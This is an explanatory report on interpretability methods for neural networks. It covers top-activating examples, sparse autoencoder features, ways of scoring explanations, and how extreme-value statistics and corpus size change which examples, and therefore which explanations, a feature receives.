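# Top-activating examples and the statistics of feature explanations

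## What are top-activating examples, and how do they become an explanation?

A top-activating example is an input, usually a short passage of text or an image, that produces an unusually high output from one unit in a neural network. To find out what the unit represents, researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, keep the few that produce the unit's highest outputs, and look for what those inputs have in common. If they are all images of dogs, the researchers record "dogs" as the unit's explanation. Much research on how language models work internally starts from explanations like this.

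A list of top-activating examples contains the inputs that activate a unit most strongly within a finite, chosen collection. An equally careful reader can arrive at a different description if the collection is larger or covers other subjects, or if the list also includes inputs that activate the unit more weakly. How much the description changes is partly a statistical question and partly an experimental one, and both depend on how researchers make the lists and test the descriptions.

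### Neurons and learned features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that each layer revises in turn. A neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, follow the usual convention that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

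Neurons are hard to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of an existing model. It takes the list of numbers x at some layer and computes a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where training sets the matrix W and the vector b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries in f, so typically fewer than 1% of entries are non-zero on a given input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. Researchers hope that each entry then stands for a single concept.

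SAE training does not label the entries, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to, just as with a neuron. The statistical difficulties are the same in both cases, so "feature" here means any unit whose activation somebody wants to explain, whether a neuron, a direction in activation space or an entry in an SAE's list.

### From a corpus to a description

People first did this work by hand. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, list studies of image networks from 2015 onward in which crowdsourced raters looked at the images that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether a proposed label fitted them. Doing this by hand is impractical for a modern language model, and Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model,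 to write and check explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Later pipelines use many different settings but follow nearly the same outline.

The process starts with a reference corpus, a fixed body of text that generally resembles the model's training data. Bills and colleagues used 50,000 excerpts, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 course notes on the method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens. The model processes every piece while a program records each feature's activation at each token. The records amount to a table with a row for every token and a column for every feature, and for an SAE nearly all the entries are zero.

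To explain one feature, the program sorts that feature's column and takes the k passages with the highest values, called the top-k examples. It then cuts each passage down to a window around the activating token, so that the reader can see the context without reading a full page. Both k and the window size vary a good deal. Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the top 20 excerpts. Paulo and colleagues show 40 examples of 32 tokens each, and they expect to describe features badly when the relevant context is longer than that. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, keep ten tokens on either side of the activating one and collect ten top examples plus five more sampled with weights based on activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes top-k selection with quantile sampling (drawing a fixed number of examples from each band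 of the range), using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations.

A reader then has to say what the examples have in common. When the reader is a language model, it is called the explainer, and its prompt has to show where in each passage the feature fired. Bills and colleagues listed every token next to its activation. EleutherAI, a research group that published its own open-source pipeline in July 2024, left the passage as running text and put brackets around the tokens with the highest activations. In one of its examples, the bracketed words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". It is easy to see that this feature fires on idioms, but most features are harder to interpret.

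Prompts usually ask for a short explanation, often a single sentence, which restricts what the procedure can find. OpenAI listed this as a limitation when it announced the 2023 work, since a neuron may behave in a way that no short description captures, or may track a concept that people have no word for.

The explainer's description is a guess based on a few dozen passages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, calls a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior", and the last step of the pipeline tests that hypothesis. A second model, the scorer, receives the description and some passages, but not the activations, and tries to predict where the feature fires. The passages should be new, as Oikarinen and colleagues insist, because a description can fit the examples it came from but no others.

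The output of such pipelines is on Neuronpedia, a public website with a search over 50 million features and other vectors. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, each feature has a page (its "dashboard") that shows its top activations, some statistics, the tokens it makes the model more or less likely to produce next, and often an explanation that a language model wrote from the top activations. One page, for a feature of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, gives the explanation "to be". The corpus behind it is 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens, from a public text collection called the Pile. The page lists the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.005%, or about 105 tokens in the corpus.

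Another Neuronpedia page shows how much the wording of an explanation can matter. The page is for an SAE feature of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and lists a corpus of 24,576 passages and a density of 0.012%. The explanation is "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models", but the tokens the feature most promotes are nearly all forms of "explanation" and "explain". Machine learning may be part of what the feature represents, or it may only be the topic of the passages the explainer happened to see. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the site's launch post, acknowledges that maximum activating examples can mislead, and gives this as the reason users can enter their own text and see whether the feature fires.

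### What the scores measure

Simulation is the original method of scoring an explanation. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage and predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. If a is the true value at a token and s the predicted one, this is the average of (a − mean of a)(s − mean of s), divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, in which they replaced the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how far its output changed. This took a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation was a reasonable proxy.

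By this measure most of the first explanations were poor. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which, according to OpenAI, means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) count about 1,700 neurons at that level in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The limit to top-activating behavior matters because, as they point out, each score is based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. This choice biases the result, and later methods try to correct it.

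Detection is simpler than simulation because the scorer only has to identify which passages activate the feature, not which tokens do or how strongly. EleutherAI tests each explanation on 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages that don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that an SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so a predictor that only outputs "on" or "off" already captures most of the variation. Detection also uses far fewer prompt tokens. By EleutherAI's count, five examples take about 780 with detection and about 24,000 with simulation.

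Fuzzing works at the level of the token. Some passages have marks on the tokens that activate the feature, others have marks on the wrong tokens, and the scorer judges which passages are marked correctly. The version on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page uses 100 activating passages, ten from each of ten bands, and 100 non-activating passages with marks on random tokens. The score is the average of two rates: how often the scorer accepts correct marks and how often it rejects incorrect ones. A scorer that accepts 80 of the activating passages and rejects 90 of the non-activating ones gets 0.85, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.5.

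An explanation can score differently on detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" identifies the right token in any passage where the feature is active, so it will do well on fuzzing. In detection, the same explanation leads the scorer to also accept "the bus stop" if the test items include such a passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

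### Recall and precision

The "stop" explanation is too broad. An explanation can also be too narrow, and the two faults need separate numbers. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate them with six images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their example neuron fires only on pets, so it is active on the first three images and inactive on the rest.

Recall is the share of a feature's activating inputs that fit its explanation. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. If the neuron's explanation is "dog", recall is 2/3 because two of the three activating images show dogs, and precision is 1 because both dog images activate the neuron. If the explanation is "animal", recall is 1 because all three activating images show animals, but precision is 0.5 because only three of the six animal images activate the neuron.

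| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Only "pet" has full marks in both the precision and recall columns. We need both measures to distinguish it from "animal", which also has full recall, and "cat", which also has full precision.

Every item on a top-k list activates the feature, so a person who checks an explanation against the list is measuring recall (the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers) on the strongest inputs only. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this equivalence for the crowdsourced ratings described above. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo never appear on the list, so even a careful reader can't tell from it that "animal" is too broad.

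Purity, another score from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *FADE*, measures how exclusive a feature's high activations are to the concept in the explanation. A language model rates natural texts, sampled at various levels of activation, according to whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. Puri and colleagues discard the middle group and rank the rest from highest to lowest activation. For each text that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the texts up to and including that one contain it. Purity is the average of these shares, a measure known as average precision. For example, if the first, second and fourth of five ranked texts contain the concept, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and purity is about 0.92. If the two texts without the concept came first, the shares would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and purity would be about 0.48. The score falls when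 something unrelated also produces high activations, as happens with a polysemantic feature.

An explanation can have high purity and still be too broad. One feature in *FADE* fires on the expression "under someone's belt", and its explanation was "belt". Purity was high because the strongly activating texts contained the word "belt". But when a language model wrote new texts from that explanation, they did not reliably activate the feature.

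Precision and recall are easy to confuse here because they swap depending on what is treated as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction and the activation as the truth, while Puri and colleagues treat the activation as a detector and the concept as the truth. The "precision" in the purity formula is the share of strongly activating texts that contain the concept, which was called recall in the pets example.

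"Sensitivity" and "specificity" are ambiguous in the same way. In statistics, sensitivity is another word for recall, and on Neuronpedia's fuzzing page the corresponding rate is a share of the times the feature was active. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples, which is precision. The AI company Anthropic has used "specificity" for what *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* restates as the probability that the feature is relevant given that it activates. This quantity is closer to recall, though many readers would expect specificity to resemble precision. From here on, this report uses recall and precision as the table defines them, and translates results stated in terms of sensitivity or specificity.

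### Why researchers start at the top

People have sensible reasons to rely on top-k lists, even though such a list cannot show when an explanation is too broad. The lists take little extra computation to produce. A program that is already running the model over a corpus only has to keep, for each feature, the k passages that activate it most strongly so far, and a single pass covers every feature. A person can then read the result in a minute or two without any statistical training.

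Reading random text instead is nearly useless for a feature that rarely fires. The "to be" feature has a density of 0.005%, so twenty random passages of 128 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total, would contain about 0.13 activations on average. Most such samples would contain none. Bills and colleagues found that their explainer worked better with highly activating excerpts than with random ones.

The strongest examples are a reasonable place to get a first idea of what a feature is about. An SAE rebuilds the model's state by adding up its active features, each in proportion to its activation, so a feature contributes most where its activation is highest. Its meaning also tends to be easiest to see there. EleutherAI found that weak activations are often less related to the concept the feature seems to represent, and that scorers have more trouble with them. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations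 from top examples alone are often more concise and specific, and describe those examples accurately, but fail to capture the whole distribution. Examples from the full range sometimes produced explanations too broad to mean much.

For most features, much of the field now goes no further than that first idea. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote that researchers increasingly leave language models to both write and score explanations. When people inspect features themselves, they typically look at about a hundred of the 16,384 to 262,144 features in an SAE.

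## Why is a top-activating list a sample of extremes?

A top-k list contains the largest values in a sample. Statisticians have long studied such values, and their results show how much of a feature's behaviour a list of 20 examples covers and how much the list is likely to change with more text.

Suppose a program records a feature's activation on N inputs that come independently from one source, and sorts the values from largest to smallest. Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics. The k-th largest, M_k, is the weakest activation on the top-k list, and it lies below a level x exactly when fewer than k inputs reach x. If each input has probability p of reaching x, then

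P(M_k < x) = Σ C(N, m) p^m (1 − p)^(N − m), summed over m from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m inputs out of N. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, give this formula, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. One consequence is that the share of the whole source lying above M_k averages k/(N + 1), or almost exactly k/N. The list therefore estimates what lies beyond the 1 − k/N quantile, the level that a share k/N of all inputs exceed. The typical error in that share is about 1/√k of its size, which is 22% for 20 examples, whatever the feature.

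For the top 20 of 10 million tokens, k/N is two in a million, but the share of the feature's firings they cover depends on how often it fires. If the feature fires on 1,000 of the 10 million tokens, the 20 examples are the top 2% of its firings, and the reader doesn't see the rest. If it fires on 100,000, they are the top 0.02%. The "to be" feature on Neuronpedia fires about 105 times in its corpus, so 20 examples would cover 19% of its firings.

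Differences of this size occur within a single SAE. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when features are ranked by how often they fire, firing frequency falls roughly as a power law, with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2 in the middle of the range and a steeper drop among the rarest features. In that middle range, a feature ten times further down the ranking fires 10 to 16 times less often, so the same k covers a share of its firings 10 to 16 times as large.

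If k grew in proportion to N, the list would always cover the same share of the corpus, and M_k would converge to a fixed quantile with Gaussian (bell-shaped) error. *Exact extreme, order and sum statistics* (2023) restates this standard result. In practice, k stays at 10, 20 or 40 however large the corpus is, so enlarging the corpus moves the list further into the tail.

### Two limit theorems

To predict the values on a top-activating list, we need to know how a feature's activations are distributed far out in the tail, where data are scarce. Two theorems narrow the possible shapes of that tail to one family of curves.

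The extreme value theorem concerns the maximum of a block of N inputs. If F(x) is the probability that a single activation is at most x, the maximum of N independent ones is at most x with probability F(x)^N. Suppose we shift and rescale the maximum so that it doesn't run off to infinity as N grows. If its distribution then approaches any limit, apart from a single fixed value, the limit is the generalized extreme value distribution:

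G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, which arises from Gaussian and exponential tails. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet distribution, which arises from heavy tails that fall off only as a power of x. A negative ξ gives the Weibull distribution, which arises from values with an upper bound. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses this family to model extreme values in classifiers and points out its main advantage, that only the tail of the original distribution matters.

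The threshold theorem concerns all the values above some high level u. Take the amounts y by which they exceed u. As u rises, the distribution of y approaches the generalized Pareto distribution,

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

or 1 − exp(−y/β) when ξ = 0, where β is a scale and ξ is the same number as in the first formula. The theorem applies to the same distributions as the extreme value theorem. It describes a top-k list more directly, since such a list consists of everything above the (k + 1)-th largest value.

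Both results hold only in the limit of large N, and convergence can be very slow. For the Gumbel distribution, the error shrinks with the logarithm of N (Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler, 2020, *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics*). Majumdar and colleagues warn that the limiting curves are very hard to see in simulations and experiments. Anyone who has all the activations on disk will often do better with the exact formula for M_k.

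### How fast the maximum grows

The typical maximum activation over N inputs is the level that one input in N exceeds on average. For a Gaussian, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N). For an exponential tail, the chance is exp(−x), which gives x = ln N. For a heavy tail, it is x^(−α), which gives x = N^(1/α).

| Tail | Typical maximum | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million | N = 100 million | 1st ÷ 20th at 1 million |
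|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, approximate | √(2 ln N) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| Gaussian, exact | level that 1 in N exceeds | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| Exponential | ln N | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1.28 |
| Heavy, α = 4 | N^(1/4) | 10 | 32 | 100 | 2.11 |

The Gaussian rows are in standard deviations, and the exponential row is in multiples of the mean. The last column divides the level that one input in a million exceeds by the level that 20 in a million exceed. This is roughly the ratio of the first example's activation to the twentieth's on a top-activating list.

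The shape of the activation distribution's tail doesn't affect how many top examples change when the corpus grows. If a researcher adds new text from the same source until the corpus is ten times as large, each member of the new top 20 has a one in ten chance of coming from the original part, so on average two of the old examples remain.

The tail determines how much stronger the new examples are than the old ones. With a Gaussian tail, they are only slightly stronger. The list is also nearly flat, so a small change in the inputs, such as cutting the passages at different points, can reorder it. With an exponential tail, the maximum rises steadily as the corpus grows, but the gap between the first example and the twentieth stays at about 3.5 units. With a heavy tail, one or two examples may be far stronger than the rest, and we can infer little from them about what a larger corpus would contain.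 For α = 4, a second corpus ten times the size has a 38% chance of containing an input that activates the feature more than twice as strongly as anything in the first. For the other two tails, that chance is negligible at these sample sizes.

### Tests on neural networks

So far this is textbook statistics, which would apply equally well to flood levels. Researchers have tested much less of it on neural network activations.

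The most direct check is in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), which studies why many SAE features never fire. A feature that starts far below zero stays off unless some input raises it enough, so the paper estimates the largest rise to expect from 100,000 inputs. For a Gaussian, this is 4.3 standard deviations. Among random feature directions in ESM3, a protein model, the maximum was 4.5 standard deviations along the one direction plotted for a near-Gaussian layer, while the median maximum over 5,000 directions in another layer was 8.0.

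A Gaussian formula would thus have been wrong by almost a factor of two in the second layer. A two-sided exponential distribution with the same variance would give about 7.9, but so could various distributions with heavier tails, and telling them apart would require the maximum at several values of N. Simon and colleagues found that their Gaussian prediction of how many features never fire was accurate in most of the 454 layers they examined, across language, vision, protein and genomic models. But they used random directions, as in an SAE before training. Training pushes features to be zero on most inputs, so trained features probably depart further from the Gaussian.

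In *Surprise*, Bahri, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested the generalized Pareto distribution on lists from neural search engines, which turn a query and every document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. When the similarity is a dot product, the calculation is the same as for an SAE feature before the bias and the ReLU. They fitted the distribution to the top scores and used the fit to decide where to cut off the list. In a task where half the queries had no matching document, their rule was right 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the next best method. On two other datasets, it had a tiny lead on the main measure and did worse than other methods on one secondary measure. These results show that the fit is useful for search, but they are weak evidence about features.

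Before fitting, Bahri and colleagues discard the highest scores that make the fit worse, because relevant documents need not follow the same distribution as irrelevant ones. A feature's top-k list may be a similar mixture, in which a few inputs contain the concept and the others score highly by chance. In *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, Levien and GrandPre (2026) plant one input that contains the target pattern among N Gaussian background inputs. If the planted input scores s standard deviations above the background average, their condition for it to score highest amounts to ln N < s²/2. When N is larger than this allows, some background input will probably score higher.

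For s = 5, the approximate formula gives a limit of about 270,000 inputs, while the exact Gaussian tail gives about 3.5 million. By either calculation, a larger corpus can make the top of the list worse. However, the mathematical model has only one planted input, and a larger real corpus would usually contain more examples of the concept.

### One example from each block

A top-k list becomes more extreme as the corpus grows. To prevent this, *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the corpus into n separate blocks of d inputs, where d is called the depth, and keeping the strongest input from each block. The n examples are then draws from the distribution of the maximum of d inputs, which is close to an extreme value distribution if d is large. Taking the single strongest input in a corpus of N inputs is the special case n = 1 and d = N.

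Even when the depth d is too small for the limit theorem, an example lies in the top share q of all inputs with probability exactly 1 − (1 − q)^d. At a depth of 50, half of the examples lie in the top 1.4%, and at a depth of 500, half lie in the top 0.14%. A larger corpus supplies more examples at the same depth, so researchers can compare lists from corpora of different sizes, as long as the corpora come from the same kind of source.

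Bykov and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18, an image classifier. The model was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, so the output's intended meaning is known. But on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, its strongest activations come from pictures with several dogs, which belong to the class "dogsled". Images with snowy backgrounds also score highly. A reader who saw only the top few images could reasonably call the output a dogsled detector.

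Taking the strongest image from each block would produce a list with a smaller share of dogsleds than taking the strongest images overall. The validation set has an average of 50 images per class, so if we shuffle it and cut it into 100 blocks of 500, about 60 blocks will contain no dogsled picture, and the strongest image in each of those will show something else. Only about 63 of the 100 block maxima would be among the 100 strongest images overall.

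To choose the depth d, Bykov and colleagues measured how similar two outputs are by how strongly each responds to the other's examples. They compared the result with how closely related the class names are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories, and in a word-embedding model. They did not ask anyone to describe the examples. More blocks generally improved the agreement at any depth, and the best depth was 50. In a separate experiment, they replaced real images with synthetic ones optimised to maximise each output. The real examples agreed best with the synthetic ones when d was high.

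The best depth thus depends on the purpose, and 50 is probably too shallow for describing a feature. A random block of 50 validation images contains a husky only about one time in twenty, so most of the husky output's examples at that depth must show something else, presumably often other dogs. Such examples are useful for finding which classes resemble huskies but much less useful for naming the output. The paper leaves open whether people or language models write better explanations from block maxima than from a top-k list.

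### Where the assumptions fail

Like the theory above, Bykov and colleagues assume that their inputs are independent draws from one distribution. SAE feature activations on text violate this assumption in several ways.

Most activations are exactly zero. The limit theorems still apply, because they concern only the upper tail, but the relevant N is the number of firings rather than the number of tokens. For 10 million tokens, √(2 ln N) is 5.7, while a feature that fires on 1,000 of them has an effective N of 1,000, which gives 3.7. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treats features as dead during training if they go 10 million tokens without firing. A feature just above that limit would fire about once in a corpus of 10 million tokens, and the other 19 places on its top-20 list would be filled by tokens with zero activation.

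Zeros are a bigger problem for block maxima. At a density of 0.01%, 99.5% of blocks of 50 tokens contain no firing, so every token in them is tied at zero. The rarer "to be" feature would need blocks of about 46,000 tokens for 90% of them to contain a firing. Bykov and colleagues chose their depth of 50 using classifier outputs, which are non-zero on practically every image, so that choice does not apply to SAEs.

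Tokens in the same document are also dependent. A passage about tax law will activate a tax feature repeatedly, so one document may supply several of the highest activations. Statisticians describe this with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. The maximum of N dependent values behaves like the maximum of Nθ independent ones, and extremes arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021, *Some variations on the extremal index*). For example, if each value in a series is the largest of three successive random numbers, extremes typically come in threes and θ is 1/3.

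Clustering hardly changes the size of the maximum when the tail is Gaussian. If 10 million tokens are equivalent to only 1 million independent ones, √(2 ln N) falls from 5.7 to 5.3. Clustering reduces the variety of the list much more, because 20 tokens in clusters of three amount to about seven separate examples. Heavy tails make the clustering worse. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus random noise. With Gaussian noise, θ is 1, so the highest extremes don't cluster. With noise from a heavy-tailed Student distribution with α degrees of freedom, θ is 1 − |φ|^α. At φ = 0.9, this gives clusters of about three when α is 4 and about five when α is 2. θ would be easy to estimate for real features from stored activations, but these estimates don't seem to be part of any standard pipeline.

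Pipelines that rank passages by their strongest token remove most of this repetition, since they take one maximum from each block of, say, 256 tokens. This also changes what the list covers. If a feature's 1,000 firings come in clusters of five, with each cluster in its own passage, only 200 passages activate it, and the top 20 are 10% of those. Two passages from the same document can still both appear on the list.

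Blocks of consecutive inputs work well for text if each block is longer than a document, because a cluster then usually falls within one block and yields one example. An image collection sorted by class needs to be shuffled first. Otherwise each block would contain only one class, and most of the examples for the husky output would be the highest-scoring images from other classes, such as fish or teapots.

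Duplicates are harder to deal with than neighbouring tokens. Text collections from the web contain many copies of the same licence, advertisement or news story, and every copy with the same context produces the same activation. A passage with 20 copies can fill a top-20 list by itself. The extremal index does not help, because its standard theory requires distant parts of the sequence to be nearly independent, and copies may be anywhere in the corpus. Random blocks only spread the copies out. If the passage is the strongest input in every block that contains it, its 20 copies will supply about 18 of 100 block maxima. The remedy is to remove duplicates before ranking.

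Bounded activations cause problems mainly when many inputs reach the bound. If a neuron's output cannot exceed 1, its maximum approaches 1 as the corpus grows, and ξ is usually negative. The strongest examples then differ by tiny amounts, so their order means little. If the network clips large values to exactly 1, a noticeable share of inputs may tie for first place, and the "top 20" becomes whichever tied inputs the program happened to keep. The theorem that Buriticá and colleagues use for the extremal index excludes this case. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum passage length has finitely many possible inputs, so all its activations are bounded, but there are so many possible inputs that this bound will rarely matter in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

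The assumption of a single distribution is the hardest to check. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports anecdotally that the activations of SAE features often have several peaks, especially in early layers. The peaks may correspond to different kinds of input. If the upper tail comes entirely from one kind, a feature for two concepts may show only one of them in its top-k list. Another corpus may contain these kinds of input in different proportions or lack some of them, and work on the language model BERT suggests that this can change what a neuron appears to represent.

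## How does the size of the corpus change the explanation?

The top-activating examples from a larger corpus activate the feature more strongly, but they may show a different concept from the examples in a smaller corpus. This can happen even when all the added text comes from the same source as the original.

### A constructed example with two concepts

As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature responds to two unrelated concepts, A and B. It fires on A once per 1,000 tokens and on B once per million tokens. Its activations are normally distributed for each concept, with a mean of 3 for A, a mean of 8 for B, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. B makes up 0.1% of the feature's firings, whatever the size of the corpus.

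To predict a list of ten examples, we need the activation level t that ten tokens exceed on average. A corpus of N tokens contains about N/1,000 firings on A and N/1,000,000 on B, so t solves

(N/1,000) · Q(t − 3) + (N/1,000,000) · Q(t − 8) = 10,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the expected number of As above t, and the second is the expected number of Bs.

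With 1 million tokens, t is 5.37, which is 2.37 standard deviations above the mean for As. About 0.9% of the 1,000 As, or nine, exceed it, and the single B almost certainly does too. With 10 million tokens, t is 6.72. Only one A in 10,000 exceeds that, so the list contains one of the 10,000 As and nine of the ten Bs.

| Tokens | Firings on A | Firings on B | Level t | As above t | Bs above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
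| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.29 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 5.37 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 10 | 6.72 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100 | 9.28 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Actual lists vary around these averages. About 37% of corpora with 1 million tokens would contain no B. At 10 million tokens, some corpora contain fewer than ten Bs and others contain more than the list can hold, which lowers the average number of Bs on the list to about 8.3.

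The top-activating examples from the larger corpus are less typical of the feature. A reader with the smallest corpus would explain the feature as "A", which covers 99.9% of its firings. A reader with the largest would explain it as "B", which covers only 0.1% of firings and 0.27% of total activation. That reader would see no sign of a mistake, because the strongest A would rank only about 75th.

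The smaller corpus is also flawed, because its top examples give no hint of B. Finding out what an activation of 8 means requires the larger corpus. The list of top examples shows both concepts, and so reveals that the feature is polysemantic, only when the corpus has between about 1 million and 10 million tokens. By 20 million tokens, the As have practically disappeared from the list.

Corpora in use span this whole range. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens for its experiments on explanation scores. With those 320,000 tokens, the top ten would be all As about 73% of the time. The 2.1 million tokens behind the "to be" page on Neuronpedia would give about eight As and two Bs. For another set of SAEs on the same model, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a dashboard corpus of 36,864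 passages of 128 tokens. Those 4.7 million tokens would give about half As and half Bs. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues use would give mostly Bs.

The effect requires the rarer concept to activate the feature more strongly. If B had the same mean activation as A, it would fill 0.1% of the places on the list at every corpus size. The example shows that the effect can happen, but nobody seems to have counted how many real features have a rare but strong second concept.

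### Stronger inputs than the corpus contains

Early evidence about sample size comes from image networks. In *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) developed a method for finding the images that brain cells respond to most, and tested it on artificial networks. For one output unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier, the highest activation they recorded across all 1,431,167 images in ImageNet was 40.55.

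A genetic algorithm then searched for a stronger image. A generative network turned lists of numbers into images, and the algorithm kept recombining and altering the lists whose images activated the unit most. After 10,000 images, it had found one with an activation of 72.42, 1.8 times the ImageNet maximum. Across seven networks, the search found a stronger image than the best ImageNet image for the vast majority of units.

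To measure how much a smaller sample would miss, Xiao and Kreiman also drew random samples from ImageNet and compared the strongest activation in each with the maximum over the full collection. Experiments on the visual cortex typically use between 100 and 10,000 images, and in samples of that size the strongest activation was well below the full maximum. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, as it would if the distribution of activations had an exponential tail.

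Because the maximum activation grows so slowly, enlarging the corpus is an inefficient way to find a unit's strongest inputs. If the CaffeNet unit's maximum were exactly proportional to ln N, matching the optimized image would take about 100 billion ImageNet-like images. This is a loose extrapolation from one unit, and natural images may never activate it that strongly.

The strongest possible input is also unlikely to make the best example. For CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output, the top ImageNet image was a photograph of a loudspeaker. The optimized image had loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object, so a reader shown only that image would have more trouble naming the output.

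Text shows a similar pattern. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) optimizes prompts for a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that reacts to phrases such as "for example". The optimized prompts include strings such as "for EX'd example", which combine several variants of the phrase. They suggest that the neuron responds more strongly when several variants occur together, a detail that ordinary examples might not reveal. But such strings would be almost impossible to find in training data, so the prompts are a poor guide to when the neuron fires in practice.

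### Features with too few examples

Many SAE features hardly fire often enough to fill a list of top examples, whereas every corpus in the constructed example contains plenty of firings. Paulo and colleagues counted firings over their 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 for an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15%, or about 20,000 features, never fired. For an SAE with 16,000 features on the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

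A wider SAE tends to have rarer features. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that keep 50 features active on every token, whatever their width. With eight times as many features, each fires one-eighth as often on average, so the corpus has to grow with the SAE to provide the same number of examples per feature.

The counts also depend on the length and source of the text. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on passages of 256 tokens. The share fell to 5% when they used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. When they kept the short passages but switched to the Pile, which is closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%.

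Nearly all the features fire within 256 tokens on the Pile, so a need for longer context can't be the general explanation for the tenth of features affected by the first change. Many of the silent features probably respond to material that is rare in RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data.

A feature that fires once per million tokens would fire only 2.1 times on average in a dashboard corpus like the one behind the "to be" page. If the firings occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

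| Firings in the corpus | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 or more | 35% |

The chance of filling a list of ten examples is less than one in 10,000. Firings in text usually cluster. If they come in groups of five, the chance of seeing none rises to 66%, and any examples the dashboard shows may all come from one passage. A reader then can't separate what the feature responds to from the topic of that passage.

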